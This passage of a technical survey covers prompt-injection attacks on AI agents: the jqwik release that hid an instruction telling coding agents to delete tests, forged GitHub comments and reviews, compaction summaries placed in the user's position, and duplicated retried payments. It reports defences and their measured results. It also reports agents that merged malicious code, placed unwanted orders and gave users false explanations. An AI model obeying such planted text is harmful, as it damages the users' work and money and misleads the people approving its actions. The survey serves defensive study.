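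Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, found the line on 27 May, after an automatic update brought the new version into his project. He decompiled the library to see where the text came from and reported it to jqwik. *Protestware for coding agents* (2026) points out that the method that printed it was named printMessageForCodingAgents, so Link hadn't disguised its purpose in the source code. In the release notes, Link also strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents, but he apparently didn't mention the instruction or how the library hid it.

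Security tools were unlikely to detect this release. Package scanners typically look for network connections, changes to files and scrambled code, but the release only printed a short English sentence. It also passed checks on who built the package, because the real maintainer had released it in the normal way. Crosley (2026), in *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker*, observes that such checks assume the maintainer isn't attacking the users.

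Maintainers had used their packages for protest before. In 2022, one release of the JavaScript package node-ipc overwrote files on computers with Russian and Belarusian IP addresses, and several other packages displayed anti-war messages. Like those messages, Link's version only produced text, and the harm depended on an agent reading and obeying it. *Protestware for coding agents* tentatively calls Link's version the first such protest aimed at a program.

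### Link's reasons and the objections

Link considers generative AI unethical. According to Jacobs's *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, Link had argued earlier that the technology's benefits don't outweigh its energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and unresolved intellectual property questions. In the discussion of Batllet's report, Link called the line "openly communicated resistance".

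Anyone who read the source code could see the message, but far more people run a library's tests than read its source, and version 1.10.0 hid the message from anyone watching in a terminal. Link's documentation described this as a courtesy to human readers. That may have been his intention, but hiding the message also made it harder for users to discover that their agents were receiving instructions to delete their work.

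Batllet objected that the instruction was as destructive as possible, couldn't be turned off and didn't ask the agent to warn the user first. He said he didn't object to discouraging agents. He also pointed out that an agent has no interests of its own, so the person whose files it deleted would be the one harmed. HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, made the related criticism that the instruction covered tests written by users as well as Link's own code.

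OSnews' *Open source project contains hidden instruction for "AI" agents* took Link's side, arguing that people who let an AI add someone else's code to their work without understanding it are themselves to blame. The argument is more persuasive when applied to someone whose agent has just chosen jqwik than to a team that had used it for years and received the new version in a routine update. Such a team might have thousands of lines of handwritten tests. It could recover anything it had committed to version control, but not its most recent work.

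Link then added an explanation of the printed line to the documentation. Jacobs quotes an email in which Link wrote that he was receiving threats and wouldn't comment further until he had consulted a lawyer.

He also softened the instruction. The instruction in version 1.10.1, released by 29 May, no longer includes a request to delete anything. According to the jqwik user guide, the library now outputs a line telling AI agents not to use jqwik and to ignore all results from its tests. The line is visible in terminals unless the user turns on a setting to hide it, and agents receive it either way.

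Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) describes the new wording as non-destructive. It is less dangerous than the old wording, but an agent that obeyed it might still disregard a failing test and tell the user that the code was ready. The ignored failure might leave no trace in the project's change history, where deleted tests would show up.

### What the agents did

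The only detailed account of an agent reading the original line comes from Batllet, who was using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. He reported that the agent noticed the instruction the first time it ran the tests, warned him and deleted nothing. It then traced the text to the library and saved a note so that later sessions would recognise it.

Crosley rightly says that this one session doesn't show how other agents would behave. It's also weak evidence about how Claude would respond to a subtler message, because an order to disregard previous instructions is one of the oldest forms of prompt injection. Such phrases also failed against Pasquini and colleagues' debugging agents.

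Reports conflict on whether any damage occurred. Snyk says the instruction mostly didn't work. Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, a Romanian news article that cites The Register, says that several agents obeyed and removed important files. It doesn't identify any of the agents or projects, so the claim remains unconfirmed. Jacobs's article says in its headline that the trick "almost worked", but the only agent behaviour it describes is Claude's refusal.

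Nobody has published a rate of harm for jqwik either. To estimate one, researchers would need to know how many agents read output from version 1.10.0 and what each did next. Deletions could also go unreported if developers didn't connect them with a line of output they had never seen.

### Why good advice is harder to filter

The jqwik instruction is relatively easy to recognise because it tells the reader to abandon its task, and deleting the tests would not help with the user's request. The hidden characters are another clue. Crosley suggests flagging output that contains codes for erasing text, but acknowledges that authors could hide text in other ways. This check would raise false alarms because ordinary progress bars also use such codes. It would also miss version 1.10.1, which hides nothing by default.

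The 0DIN error contains much less for a filter to detect. The user really hasn't initialised the package, and it won't work until they do. Legitimate software routinely produces errors like this. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code, may refuse to save a change until the user has set a name and email address, and its error includes the commands for doing so. An agent that ignored this advice would be less useful and no safer. A filter that let all such advice through would also let through the 0DIN error, but one that removed it would block the fixes that the regeneration loop is meant to find.

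An agent that doubted Tenet's fake Sentry report could try to reproduce the crash and find nothing wrong. The same check wouldn't help with the 0DIN error, because the error would occur again and make the advice look more reliable.

The programmer Simon Willison, writing about a different attack on coding agents, accepts a reader's distinction between two kinds of attack. In one, the model obeys malicious instructions. In the other, called a "confused environment" attack, the agent's surroundings turn its reasonable behaviour into an exploit. The 0DIN demonstration has features of both. Claude Code followed an instruction from the attacker, but the instruction was sensible as written. The danger was in the script it led Claude Code to run, which a filter that checks only the error would miss.

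This also limits how much protection users get from the rule that an agent should ask them before running any command that first appeared in tool output. Claude Code would have shown the developer a short, ordinary setup command that also appeared in the project's own notes, and most developers would probably have approved it.

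## Approvals altered by summaries, retries and forged authorship

Approvals can go wrong even when the user knows what they are approving, because the software or the model later loses track of who approved what. Three studies from 2026 trace this to summaries of long sessions, requests repeated after a crash, and comments with a forged author.

Unlike the attack on the door database, misleading summaries, retries and forged authorship need not change the permissions stored in the system the agent works on. A misleading summary or a retry corrupts the record kept by the component that enforces permissions, while a forged author causes the model to attribute the advice it follows to the wrong source. Only the retry problem begins with a failure; the other two can happen without a crash or an error.

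### Deriving permissions from the user's request

Some authorisers derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one that keeps a list of rules, each allowing or forbidding a particular tool with particular arguments. A model writes the rules, but ordinary software checks every tool call against them and blocks any call that no rule allows.

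In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. A logic solver then compares the new rules with the old ones. Rules that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect at once, but someone has to approve any that widen them. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model proposes a rule for sending email, the solver will detect the wider permission and the approver can refuse it.

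Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval. But the guarantee depends on the approver, because a developer can set Progent to accept every change automatically.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model plans the sequence of tool calls and lists the expected arguments for each. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, a planted instruction to book one from London to New York fails the check, even though it uses the same tool. The agent may depart from the plan to read data. If it tries to change or send something that the plan doesn't include, another model judges whether this fits the user's request. If it doesn't, DRIFT refers the decision to the user. DRIFT also removes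 planted instructions from tool results before they enter the agent's memory. With GPT-4o mini, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 1.4%.

Both systems need to know which words are the user's.

### How a summary takes the user's place

When a long session approaches the limit of the model's context window, the software compacts it by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary written by a model. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex when it compacted sessions locally. Every time, the software inserted the summary as the latest message from the user. The program's code fixes where the summary goes, so the large number of compactions adds little evidence. Fei and colleagues also found the practice in the code of eight other agents and frameworks,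 including Gemini CLI and LangChain.

An authoriser that takes the latest user message as the request will therefore treat the summary as the request. Suppose a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one of the transactions contains a planted instruction to pay the attacker. The agent tries to obey, but Progent blocks the transfer because a question about spending doesn't require one. The session then compacts, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. When the user next tells the agent to continue, Progent derives new rules from the summary and enforces them correctly, but the one transfer they allow is to the attacker's account.

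This result applies to a modified version of Progent. The published integrations derive their rules from the first request in a session, so later summaries cannot affect them. Fei and colleagues derived new rules for each request because the agent completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions under the original arrangement, compared with 41 of 60 after the change. The modification is reasonable, since people usually ask for more than one thing in a session. Neither Claude Code nor Codex comes with Progent, so the experiments show what could happen if a developer added it.

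A summary can also misstate what a user has authorised when no attacker is involved. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report that a summary presented the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorised.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

Fei and colleagues put the same summaries in two places to check that the summary's position was responsible. In the user's position, they led Progent to allow something new in 21 of 30 banking tests, and to include the attacker's account in the rules in 16. As tool results, they changed nothing in 28 tests. In a separate set of 100 complete attacks, 31 succeeded after compaction with Progent in place, compared with 33 with no authoriser.

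In these tests, GPT-4o mini was both the agent and the summariser, and it was told to keep exact account numbers. The newer GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 handled planted instructions better. They marked the attacker's instruction as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address, and the authoriser then usually left it out of the rules.

The newer models did much worse when the attacker planted a false fact instead of an instruction. In one test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as ordinary information. After the session was compacted, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o derived the rules from the summary, they allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When GPT-5.5 did so, they allowed it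 in 59% of cases. Rules derived from the user's own messages never allowed it.

The 59% figure is probably the better guide to current systems, and it is still high considering that the user had already given the right account. When GPT-5.4 mini acted on rules derived from the summaries, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

Fei and colleagues prove that a better summariser can't fully solve this. Suppose an authoriser sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote each part. Let p_L be the probability that it allows a payment when a legitimate source supplied the account number, and p_A the probability when the attacker did. Then

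p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance between them, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If the distance is 0.1, an authoriser that allows 90% of genuine payments must also allow at least 80% of forged ones. An attacker who closely imitates the landlord's usual notices can bring the distance near zero. Planted instructions are easier to catch because genuine notices rarely contain orders to an AI agent.

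Leaving account numbers out of summaries doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers wrote a prompt to do this, the rules still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking tests. Many rules permitted a payment without restricting who could receive it.

### Keeping the user's own words

Fei and colleagues propose a fix in which the agent still reads the summary, but the authoriser reads only what the user wrote.

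When a user message arrives, the software attaches a tag that nobody can forge without a secret key. At compaction, it copies the tagged messages word for word and signs the ordered list. Before the authoriser derives new rules, a gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If any check fails, the system fails closed and refuses every action. The order check detects an attacker repeating an old request, and the count check detects the removal of a message, such as one in which the user cancelled a payment.

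In 40 AgentDojo runs where the agent read the summary, seven attacks succeeded without the gate and none with it. None of the eight methods tested against the gate itself got the attacker's text into the rules.

The simpler fix of moving the summary out of the user's position, without a gate, also stopped every attack. The agent completed 18 of the 40 tasks with this fix alone and 19 with the gate as well. The gate may still be worth having, because without it the authoriser in the rent test saw the request to pay the rent but not the earlier message with the landlord's account. As a result, in every session its rules did not restrict who could be paid.

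The gate gives no protection if the user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions the notice contains, because the user has then let the notice's author choose the account. Fei and colleagues have tested it only on replayed sessions and have not yet built it into a working product.

OpenAI has made a simpler change to Guardian, the Codex reviewer that checks actions against what the user authorised. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has treated summaries as the assistant's words instead of the user's. Fei and colleagues edited saved summaries so that they seemed to contain a payment request from the user. The older version of Guardian approved the attacker's payment in 5 of 33 tests, and the newer version approved it in none. Their own filter, built on the same principle, could still be fooled by copies of user messages in a file that the agent could edit. The gate rejected these copies.

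DRIFT was less vulnerable to injection through summaries because it filters tool results before they reach the summariser. In 20 tests, planted text got past the filter in 11, reached the summary in four and widened the agent's permissions in one.

By default, smolagents passes tool results to the model as user messages, so text planted in them can gain the user's authority without a summary. When Fei and colleagues combined smolagents with Progent, Progent's rules included the attacker's account in all 16 tests, and the attack succeeded in 11. They didn't test error messages, but if smolagents passes these on in the same way, a planted exception could also gain the user's authority.

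### One approval and two payments

Suppose a user confirms a transfer of $500. The authoriser issues a token that is good for one transfer, and the payment service sends the money. The connection drops before the service's reply reaches the agent, so the agent gets a timeout and requests the transfer again. The authoriser has recorded the first token as used, but it issues a second one because the new request matches what the user confirmed. The service then sends another $500 that the user didn't approve, even though the agent used each token only once.

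*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay. The authoriser has recorded that the token has been used, but not that the approval behind it has been used too. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could also cause it with a false payment-failure error.

Code-executing agents can also repeat an action when they retry after an error. Suppose an agent's program makes a payment and then crashes while formatting the receipt. The model corrects the formatting, and the regeneration loop runs the new program from the beginning. This repeats the payment unless the model has removed that step, which nothing forces it to do.

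Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat a request when they are uncertain whether the action worked. They ran models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to login credentials. The models made an equivalent second request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Every run involved an uncertain outcome, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

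### How CapLease counts the remaining uses

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, ties each approval to a record that survives a crash. The record identifies the user, the exact action and its arguments, what the action affects, the user's confirmation, and how many times the agent may perform the action. If the agent asks again, CapLease finds the existing record instead of creating a new approval. A user who wants to send a second $500 has to confirm it separately.

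Each permitted use goes through three stages. In the payment example:

1. After the user confirms the transfer, CapLease records one use as *Issued*.
2. Before the agent contacts the payment service, CapLease changes the use to *Prepared* and creates a key for this particular transfer. If two copies of the agent try to do this at once, only one can succeed.
3. The agent sends the key with the transfer. The service returns a receipt containing the same key, and CapLease marks the use as *Committed*.

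If the agent crashes after the money has moved but before the receipt arrives, the record still shows the use as Prepared. The recovery process sends the transfer again with the same key. The payment service matches the key to the first request and returns the original result without paying twice.

This requires a payment service that is idempotent, which means it treats repeated requests with the same key as one request. With any other service, CapLease can't determine whether the first payment went through, so the recovery process might pay again. Xu and colleagues confirmed this in a test with a service that ignored the keys. When the service honoured them, 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the process at various points produced no duplicate payments or other duplicate effects.

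CapLease also has to recognise the same action when a model writes it differently, for example with "500.00" instead of "500". Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests it failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%. In 324 pairs of requests with different effects, it never treated the two as the same action.

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with other authorisers in 282 test workflows. Progent, which wasn't designed to count uses, allowed a repeated action every time. SUDP, which issues single-use permissions, stopped the agent from reusing a permission but always issued a new one when asked. CapLease stopped both kinds of repetition.

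An ordinary database on the authorising server worked as well as CapLease's signed tokens when it kept the same records and followed the same stages, so developers don't need the tokens to get this protection. The three stages took about a millisecond on average, so the delay should seldom matter.

Neither design can correct an approval that was wrong from the start. When Xu and colleagues deliberately mislabelled state-changing tools as read-only, unsafe actions got through in 97% of their security tests.

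### A stranger's comment under a maintainer's name

Developers often ask coding agents to fix an error by following advice from a GitHub issue. Anyone can comment on a public issue, so a cautious developer might tell the agent to apply only the maintainer's fix. The tool that fetches the comments returns the text each commenter wrote, along with the commenter's name and role, which GitHub supplies.

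*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) shows that a stranger can get round this restriction by writing a comment whose text imitates the end of one comment and the beginning of another, with a maintainer named as the second author. The tool returns one comment, but the model reads it as two and runs the command that the "maintainer" recommends. The user authorised the maintainer's fix and the agent is still trying to carry out that request, but the attacker has corrupted its belief about who wrote the fix.

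An ordinary program wouldn't mistake text inside a comment for a separate record. In a structured format such as JSON, punctuation separates one field from the next. If a comment contains the same punctuation, the software marks it so that a program will treat it as plain text. A model doesn't apply these rules strictly and infers the structure partly from how the text looks, so it can mistake a comment that imitates a record for a real one. Across six models from late 2025, such imitations succeeded in 31% to 43% of tests with JSON. On one of them, GPT-5.2, even imitations with the wrong punctuation succeeded in 36% to 43%. Complete imitation records worked much better than a few stray fields, which succeeded in at most 20% of tests.

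This finding weakens the case for one possible defence against the Sentry attack, which is to put an outsider's text in its own labelled field. That defence helps only if the model can identify where the field ends.

### Agents that misread the data

The forged comment worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and so did a forged review. The attacker proposed a malicious code change whose description contained an imitation of the agent's own tool history. The agent concluded that it had already read the code and found it harmless, then merged the change.

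Choi and colleagues used a related attack on three web-browsing agents: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. A fake button in a product review carried the same identifier as the real "Buy Now" button, so an agent looking for more reviews bought the product. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser resisted the attack because it gives buttons random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict.

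OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports. *Agent Data Injection*, the IT company FPT IS's summary of the research, describes the shopping attack working on an agent running the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The model detected the trick only after it had placed the order.

Approval prompts offered little protection. All three coding agents ask before running shell commands by default, but they repeated their mistake about the maintainer in their explanation to the user. Choi and colleagues expect a user would probably believe the explanation and approve the command. The software would then record a genuine approval that was based on false information.

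### Defences against forged data

Choi and colleagues added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tested several defences on an agent running GPT-5.2. Ordinary planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without an added defence, but the forged data succeeded about half the time.

| Defence | How it works | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
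| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Uses a model to judge whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Separates planning from reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to the name of each field | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Keeps outside text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
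| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against rules derived from the request | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence on values | 0% |

Prompt Guard failed because the forged data contained no instructions to detect. AlignmentCheck did little better because the agent's actions fit the user's request and only the data behind them was false. Progent blocked attacks when its rules fixed the value that the attacker wanted to change, but it couldn't when the agent had to look that value up.

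CaMeL's strict version stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. Few developers would accept that loss. The normal version might have done better than 23.1% without a bug that made it lose track of where some values came from.

Random field names look more practical, since the agent still completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks. An attacker who doesn't know the code can't convincingly forge a particular field. But the defence failed when the agent used a whole list without checking the field names, for example when it added up all the transactions in an account and included a fake one.

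Choi and colleagues also tried removing suspicious punctuation from outside text. In separate tests on JSON data, this reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less on every model. But it damaged web addresses and file paths, and the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from over 80% to about 70%.

A code-executing agent may have a simpler way to avoid forged comments: the model could write a program that selects the maintainer's comments by their author field before it reads any. Because the forgery is part of the stranger's comment, the program would discard it. This should work whenever the tool returns structured data, but it depends on the model filtering the comments before reading them, so it would be safer for the developer to build the filter into the tool.

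## Screening tool results and errors before the agent uses them

A program that selects the maintainer's comments before the model reads them works at the tool boundary, where an agent's requests go out to tools and the results and errors come back. Developers can also put more general defences there. Most are designed to keep planted instructions away from the model. One, called CAGE, instead checks whether the agent's next action would still be safe if a tool result were slightly wrong. These defences can stop many planted instructions, but most of them don't catch a false value that looks ordinary.

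### Checks before, during and after a program runs

After attacking the door database, Felendler and colleagues added defences to the same agent and grouped them by whether they act before, during or after a program runs.

| Stage | Defence | Threats it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Semantic gate on tool names, files and descriptions | Instructions and misleading names that the agent meets while planning |
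| Before | Automatic inspection of the program | Dangerous system modules, disguised payloads, running an attacker's input as code |
| During | Sandbox | Data theft, access to files outside the permitted area |
| During | Monitoring, with limits on time and resources | Programs that use up memory or processor time |
| After | Semantic gate on results and exceptions | Planted exceptions, false values, malformed responses, falsified permissions |

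A semantic gate is a separate model that checks text for planted instructions before the agent reads it. The first gate compares the tools' descriptions with the user's question, and stops to warn the user if a description reads like an order. The second gate looks for instructions in results and exceptions, and checks whether a result fits what the user asked for and what the program was supposed to do. If the text fails either check, it never reaches the agent.

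In the administrator attack, the agent's first program only reads the schema, so the second gate is the first stage that can intervene, although it comes last. When that program fails, the gate can block the exception before the model writes the program that creates the administrator. If the gate misses the exception, the other two stages probably won't help, because the new program only calls tools the agent is allowed to use and is too short to reach a time or memory limit.

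A stricter inspection could flag any rewritten program that calls a tool for making changes when the failed program didn't. This could catch the rewritten program here, which adds a user even though the user's question only requires reading the database. Felendler and colleagues recommend checking rewritten programs before they run, but they don't describe this comparison. The comparison would sometimes flag legitimate work, such as when an agent explores the database first and then makes a change that the user requested.

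The full design blocked all four attacks in every trial. Felendler and colleagues don't report the number of trials, which stage stopped which attack, or how often the gates blocked legitimate results. They acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the defences.

That last gap is serious because the gate is a language model reading the attacker's text. An attacker could reword an exception until the gate accepts it, as Tenet's attacking agent did with its target. The exception in the door experiment was also presented as a critical instruction, which is much easier to spot than the routine-looking advice that got past commercial filters in Shah's tests. Felendler and colleagues have published the code for their gates, so other researchers could test them against adaptive attacks fairly easily.

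### Errors reduced to codes and fields

Any detector has to recognise disguises that attackers haven't invented yet. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), which concerns instructions hidden in images, argues that developers should instead assume a risky tool's output is hostile and limit what that output can do. Structured errors apply a similar idea to error messages. The model receives a code from a fixed list and a few typed fields, such as a number or a date, and the software either withholds the free text or marks it as untrusted.

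Suppose the agent wants the passkeys that open door C but leaves an underscore out of a column's name:

`SELECT pass_key FROM door_passkeys WHERE doorcode = 'C'`

PostgreSQL, a widely used database, would return an error like the one in the middle column.

| Part of the error | Free text | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | column "doorcode" does not exist | 42703 (undefined column) |
| Place | A copy of the line with a mark under the name | Character 42 |
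| Advice | Perhaps you meant to reference the column "door_passkeys.door_code" | Withheld |

PostgreSQL already sends the error code and position as separate fields, so the software around the agent only has to pass those on and drop the rest. An attacker who controlled the structured error could send a wrong code or position but would have nowhere to write an instruction about administrators.

The model no longer receives the hint, but the error still shows that the name starting at character 42 doesn't exist, so the model can make another call to reread the schema and find the right name. The developer could also restore the hint as a field that accepts only the names of real columns. An attacker could then point the agent to the wrong column and perhaps cause a wrong answer, but could not add anything else.

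Other errors lose more useful detail when screened. A failed test's output can contain almost anything, and an agent repairing code may need all of it. A developer might quarantine this text by giving it to a second model that has no tools and can only answer fixed questions, such as which of ten causes the text describes. An attacker could trick this model into choosing the wrong cause, but couldn't use its answer to pass an instruction to the agent.

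The developer could also leave the text in place and label it as untrusted. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, includes a defence of this kind and another in which a model rewrites the text as neutral facts. Labelling preserves the most detail but probably protects the least, because nothing ensures that the model follows the label. Choi and colleagues also showed that models often misjudge where an outsider's field ends.

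### How much agents need the advice

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examines 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Nearly all stated the cause of the failure, and 949 also told the caller what to do next. Xu and Wu then made tool calls fail in controlled tests and varied the error text. The agents ran on five OpenAI models and could only call tools. The table gives the average percentage of runs in which the agents recovered and completed the step.

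| Failure | Only "Operation failed" | Cause | Cause and correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Missing required field | 86 | 88 | 88 |
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Rate limit reached | 59 | 5 | 88 |

When the mistake was in the agent's own request, the text made almost no difference, because the agent could see what it had sent. A gate that blocked the whole error would have cost little. With an expired login, the agents needed the cause but not the advice. They depended on advice only for missing permissions and rate limits. (With a rate limit, agents that knew the cause usually gave up. Those that knew only that the call had failed often tried again, which worked because the test didn't enforce a wait.)

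The loss on missing permissions may be acceptable, because an agent that stops when a service refuses permission is safer, though less useful. The correct advice in these tests was to log in again, but an attacker would want to forge this kind of advice, which tells the agent how to get more access.

Removing advice from error messages can even help agents recover. When the error recommended a terminal command that the agent could not run, average recovery from an expired login fell from 82% to 45%. For GPT-6 Astra, the largest model of the newest generation tested, it fell from 75% to 6%. Xu and Wu then used a small model as a filter to delete every sentence about what to do next and keep those about what went wrong. This restored the average to 82%. In 764 of the surveyed messages with advice, the advice could be separated from the cause. The filter removed it from 752 of these and left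 the remaining text unchanged in 548. Processing all 949 messages cost nine US cents.

Xu and Wu built this filter to help honest agents and didn't test it against attackers, who might fool the small model too. An instruction can also look like a statement of fact. One of Patel and Pai's error variants described the planted action as already done, and two of their four models carried it out, apparently in one run each. A filter that keeps statements about the failure might keep that description.

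Agents that repair code seem to need suggested fixes more than they need the location of the fault. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) removed different parts from 65 complete bug reports. Removing the suggested fixes lowered the odds of a successful repair by 35%, while removing only the fault's location made no significant difference.

Developers can still use advice from some sources. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave three coding agents findings from a commercial code checker, along with the location of each problem and the goal of the repair, which raised the repair rate by 43 to 48 percentage points. Developers can reasonably pass on advice from a checker they chose and control, while withholding free text that outsiders can influence. But even a trusted checker's findings may include a stranger's code or data, so they still need clear limits on what each field can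 contain.

Another option is to put the advice into typed fields. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo and Chethan, 2026) describes errors that name a type of repair from a fixed list and supply the values to use in the next request. In a small test on a recipe service, with 30 runs per model and condition, these errors raised completion rates on two Anthropic models by 37 to 40 percentage points over plain-English explanations. The gain on GPT-4o mini was smaller and not statistically significant.

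Canedo and Chethan credit the structure, but the structured errors also contained the answers, such as the exact flour to use, and the plain-English ones didn't. The test therefore can't show whether the same answers would have worked as well in a sentence. Supplying the answers is also a security weakness, because the agent copies the suggested values into its next request. An attacker could supply a false account number or package name without writing any instructions.

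### Four proposals that Patel and Pai didn't test

Patel and Pai end their study of planted errors with four recommendations, which they didn't test. One is to keep error codes separate from help text, as structured errors do.

Another proposed defence is to verify that an error came from the system before the model trusts it. This would stop an outsider from imitating a tool's error. It wouldn't have stopped the attacks in the proposers' own experiment, where the attacker controlled the tool that produced the errors. Tenet's fake crash report would also have passed this check, because Sentry's server did send it.

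They also suggest flagging words such as "run", "send" and "delete" in error messages. This could cause many false alarms, since nearly a third of the messages in Xu and Wu's survey contain honest advice. It could also miss an instruction phrased as a report of something already done.

Their remaining proposal is for the agent to ask the user before doing anything an error recommends. This seems the most useful of the four, because it doesn't depend on distinguishing hostile advice from honest advice. But the software has to detect that an error prompted the action, and the user has to recognise the danger. The 0DIN error would still be a problem, because its remedy was a harmless-looking setup command for a genuine fault. Patel and Pai note that major command-line agents already ask before using sensitive tools, so the proposal matters most for agents that developers build themselves.

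### Allowing for a slightly wrong result

Authorisers usually either decide before a tool runs or accept its result as reported. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, July 2026) describes an authoriser that checks whether an action would still be allowed if the result were slightly wrong, for example because software attached the wrong source to a record or returned a number a few seconds out of date.

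Let a tool's result be z = (s, x), where s contains categories, such as the source of a record, and x contains numbers, such as a risk score. Safe(z, a) equals 1 if the policy permits action a given result z, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses how many category errors to allow for, d, and how far the numbers might be off, ε. The plausible true results are then

B(z) = {(s′, x′) : D(s, s′) ≤ d and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}

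where D counts category errors and ‖x′ − x‖ is the ordinary distance between the two sets of numbers. CAGE may allow the action only if

Safe(z′, a) = 1 for every z′ in B(z)

Delattre and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to approve a transaction after a credit check returns a risk score of 0.46. The policy accepts scores up to 0.60 from a credit check but only 0.52 from a sanctions screen, which looks for people under legal restrictions. The developer allows for one wrong source and an error of 0.10 in the score.

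| Possible error | Worst score | Limit | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Wrong source | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Wrong score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

CAGE refuses the action and refers it to a person. An authoriser that checked for each error separately would have approved it. With these limits, the two differ in this way for any score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. If two sources have limits that differ by Δ, the range's width is the smaller of Δ and ε.

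To make the decision, CAGE lists every combination of categories within d errors and finds the worst possible numbers for each. When the policy compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a limit, w·x ≤ b, CAGE only has to check that w·x + ε‖w‖ ≤ b, because ε‖w‖ is the most that the error can add to the sum. When a policy exists only as a record of past decisions, CAGE uses a model trained on those decisions. CAGE's guarantee then covers the model's outputs, which may differ from the real policy.

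Delattre and colleagues tested CAGE on data from real card transactions with a policy they wrote themselves. In 6,032 of 10,000 cases, the action was safe for the reported result but not for every plausible one. A conventional check tests only the reported result, so it allows all of these cases. A language model acting as judge allowed 92%. When the judge was told about the possible errors, it allowed 44% on average, but the rate varied widely. CAGE allowed none when it could read the policy directly and 1.5% when it used one kind of trained model.

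The zero follows from the mathematics, so it is little evidence of how useful CAGE would be in practice. That depends on how often results are wrong in this way. Delattre and colleagues found that French social-housing rules set different income limits for different zones, so a wrong zone could combine with a slightly wrong income. But they found no documented example of this in the agent systems they examined, and they don't claim that the problem is common there.

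The guarantee also assumes that every action passes through CAGE, that the software that builds the records is trustworthy, and that the errors stay within the developer's limits. In the card data, once a record was about ten seconds old, more than 5% of the scores had moved by more than 0.10. Unsafe approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1% as Delattre and colleagues allowed older records. The guarantee does not cover a compromised tool that invents a record.

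CAGE doesn't read free text, so a planted instruction can't affect its decisions. The instruction can still affect what the model proposes. In the door experiment, CAGE would have allowed the new administrator if the policy had let the agent create administrators.

### False alarms and cost

A semantic gate will probably struggle to tell legitimate advice from injected instructions. The MCP specification encourages tools to help the model correct itself, and a gate that blocks everything resembling an instruction will block much of that help. To let the help through, the gate has to judge whether the advice suits the task, and the agent itself may get that judgement wrong. Structured errors make the judgement unnecessary because they treat legitimate and hostile text the same way, but they lose useful detail.

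When CAGE could read the policy directly, it approved 57% of decisions on ordinary card transactions and 46% on server-monitoring data. The trained versions approved only 2% to 14%. Some of the refused actions were unsafe and others were false alarms, but a person would have to review all of them. Delattre and colleagues prove that any authoriser offering the same guarantee must refuse actions this close to a limit. A developer can reduce the refusals only by making the data more reliable or by accepting more risk.

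A semantic gate adds at least one model call each time a program returns a result or an error. This should add less overhead with CE-MCP than with an ordinary agent, which gets a result after every tool call. CAGE takes less than a microsecond when it can read the policy and at most 132 milliseconds with a trained model, while the agent's model takes about 2.5 seconds to write its next step. People's time reviewing refused actions would cost far more than the computing.

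### A false value with no instruction

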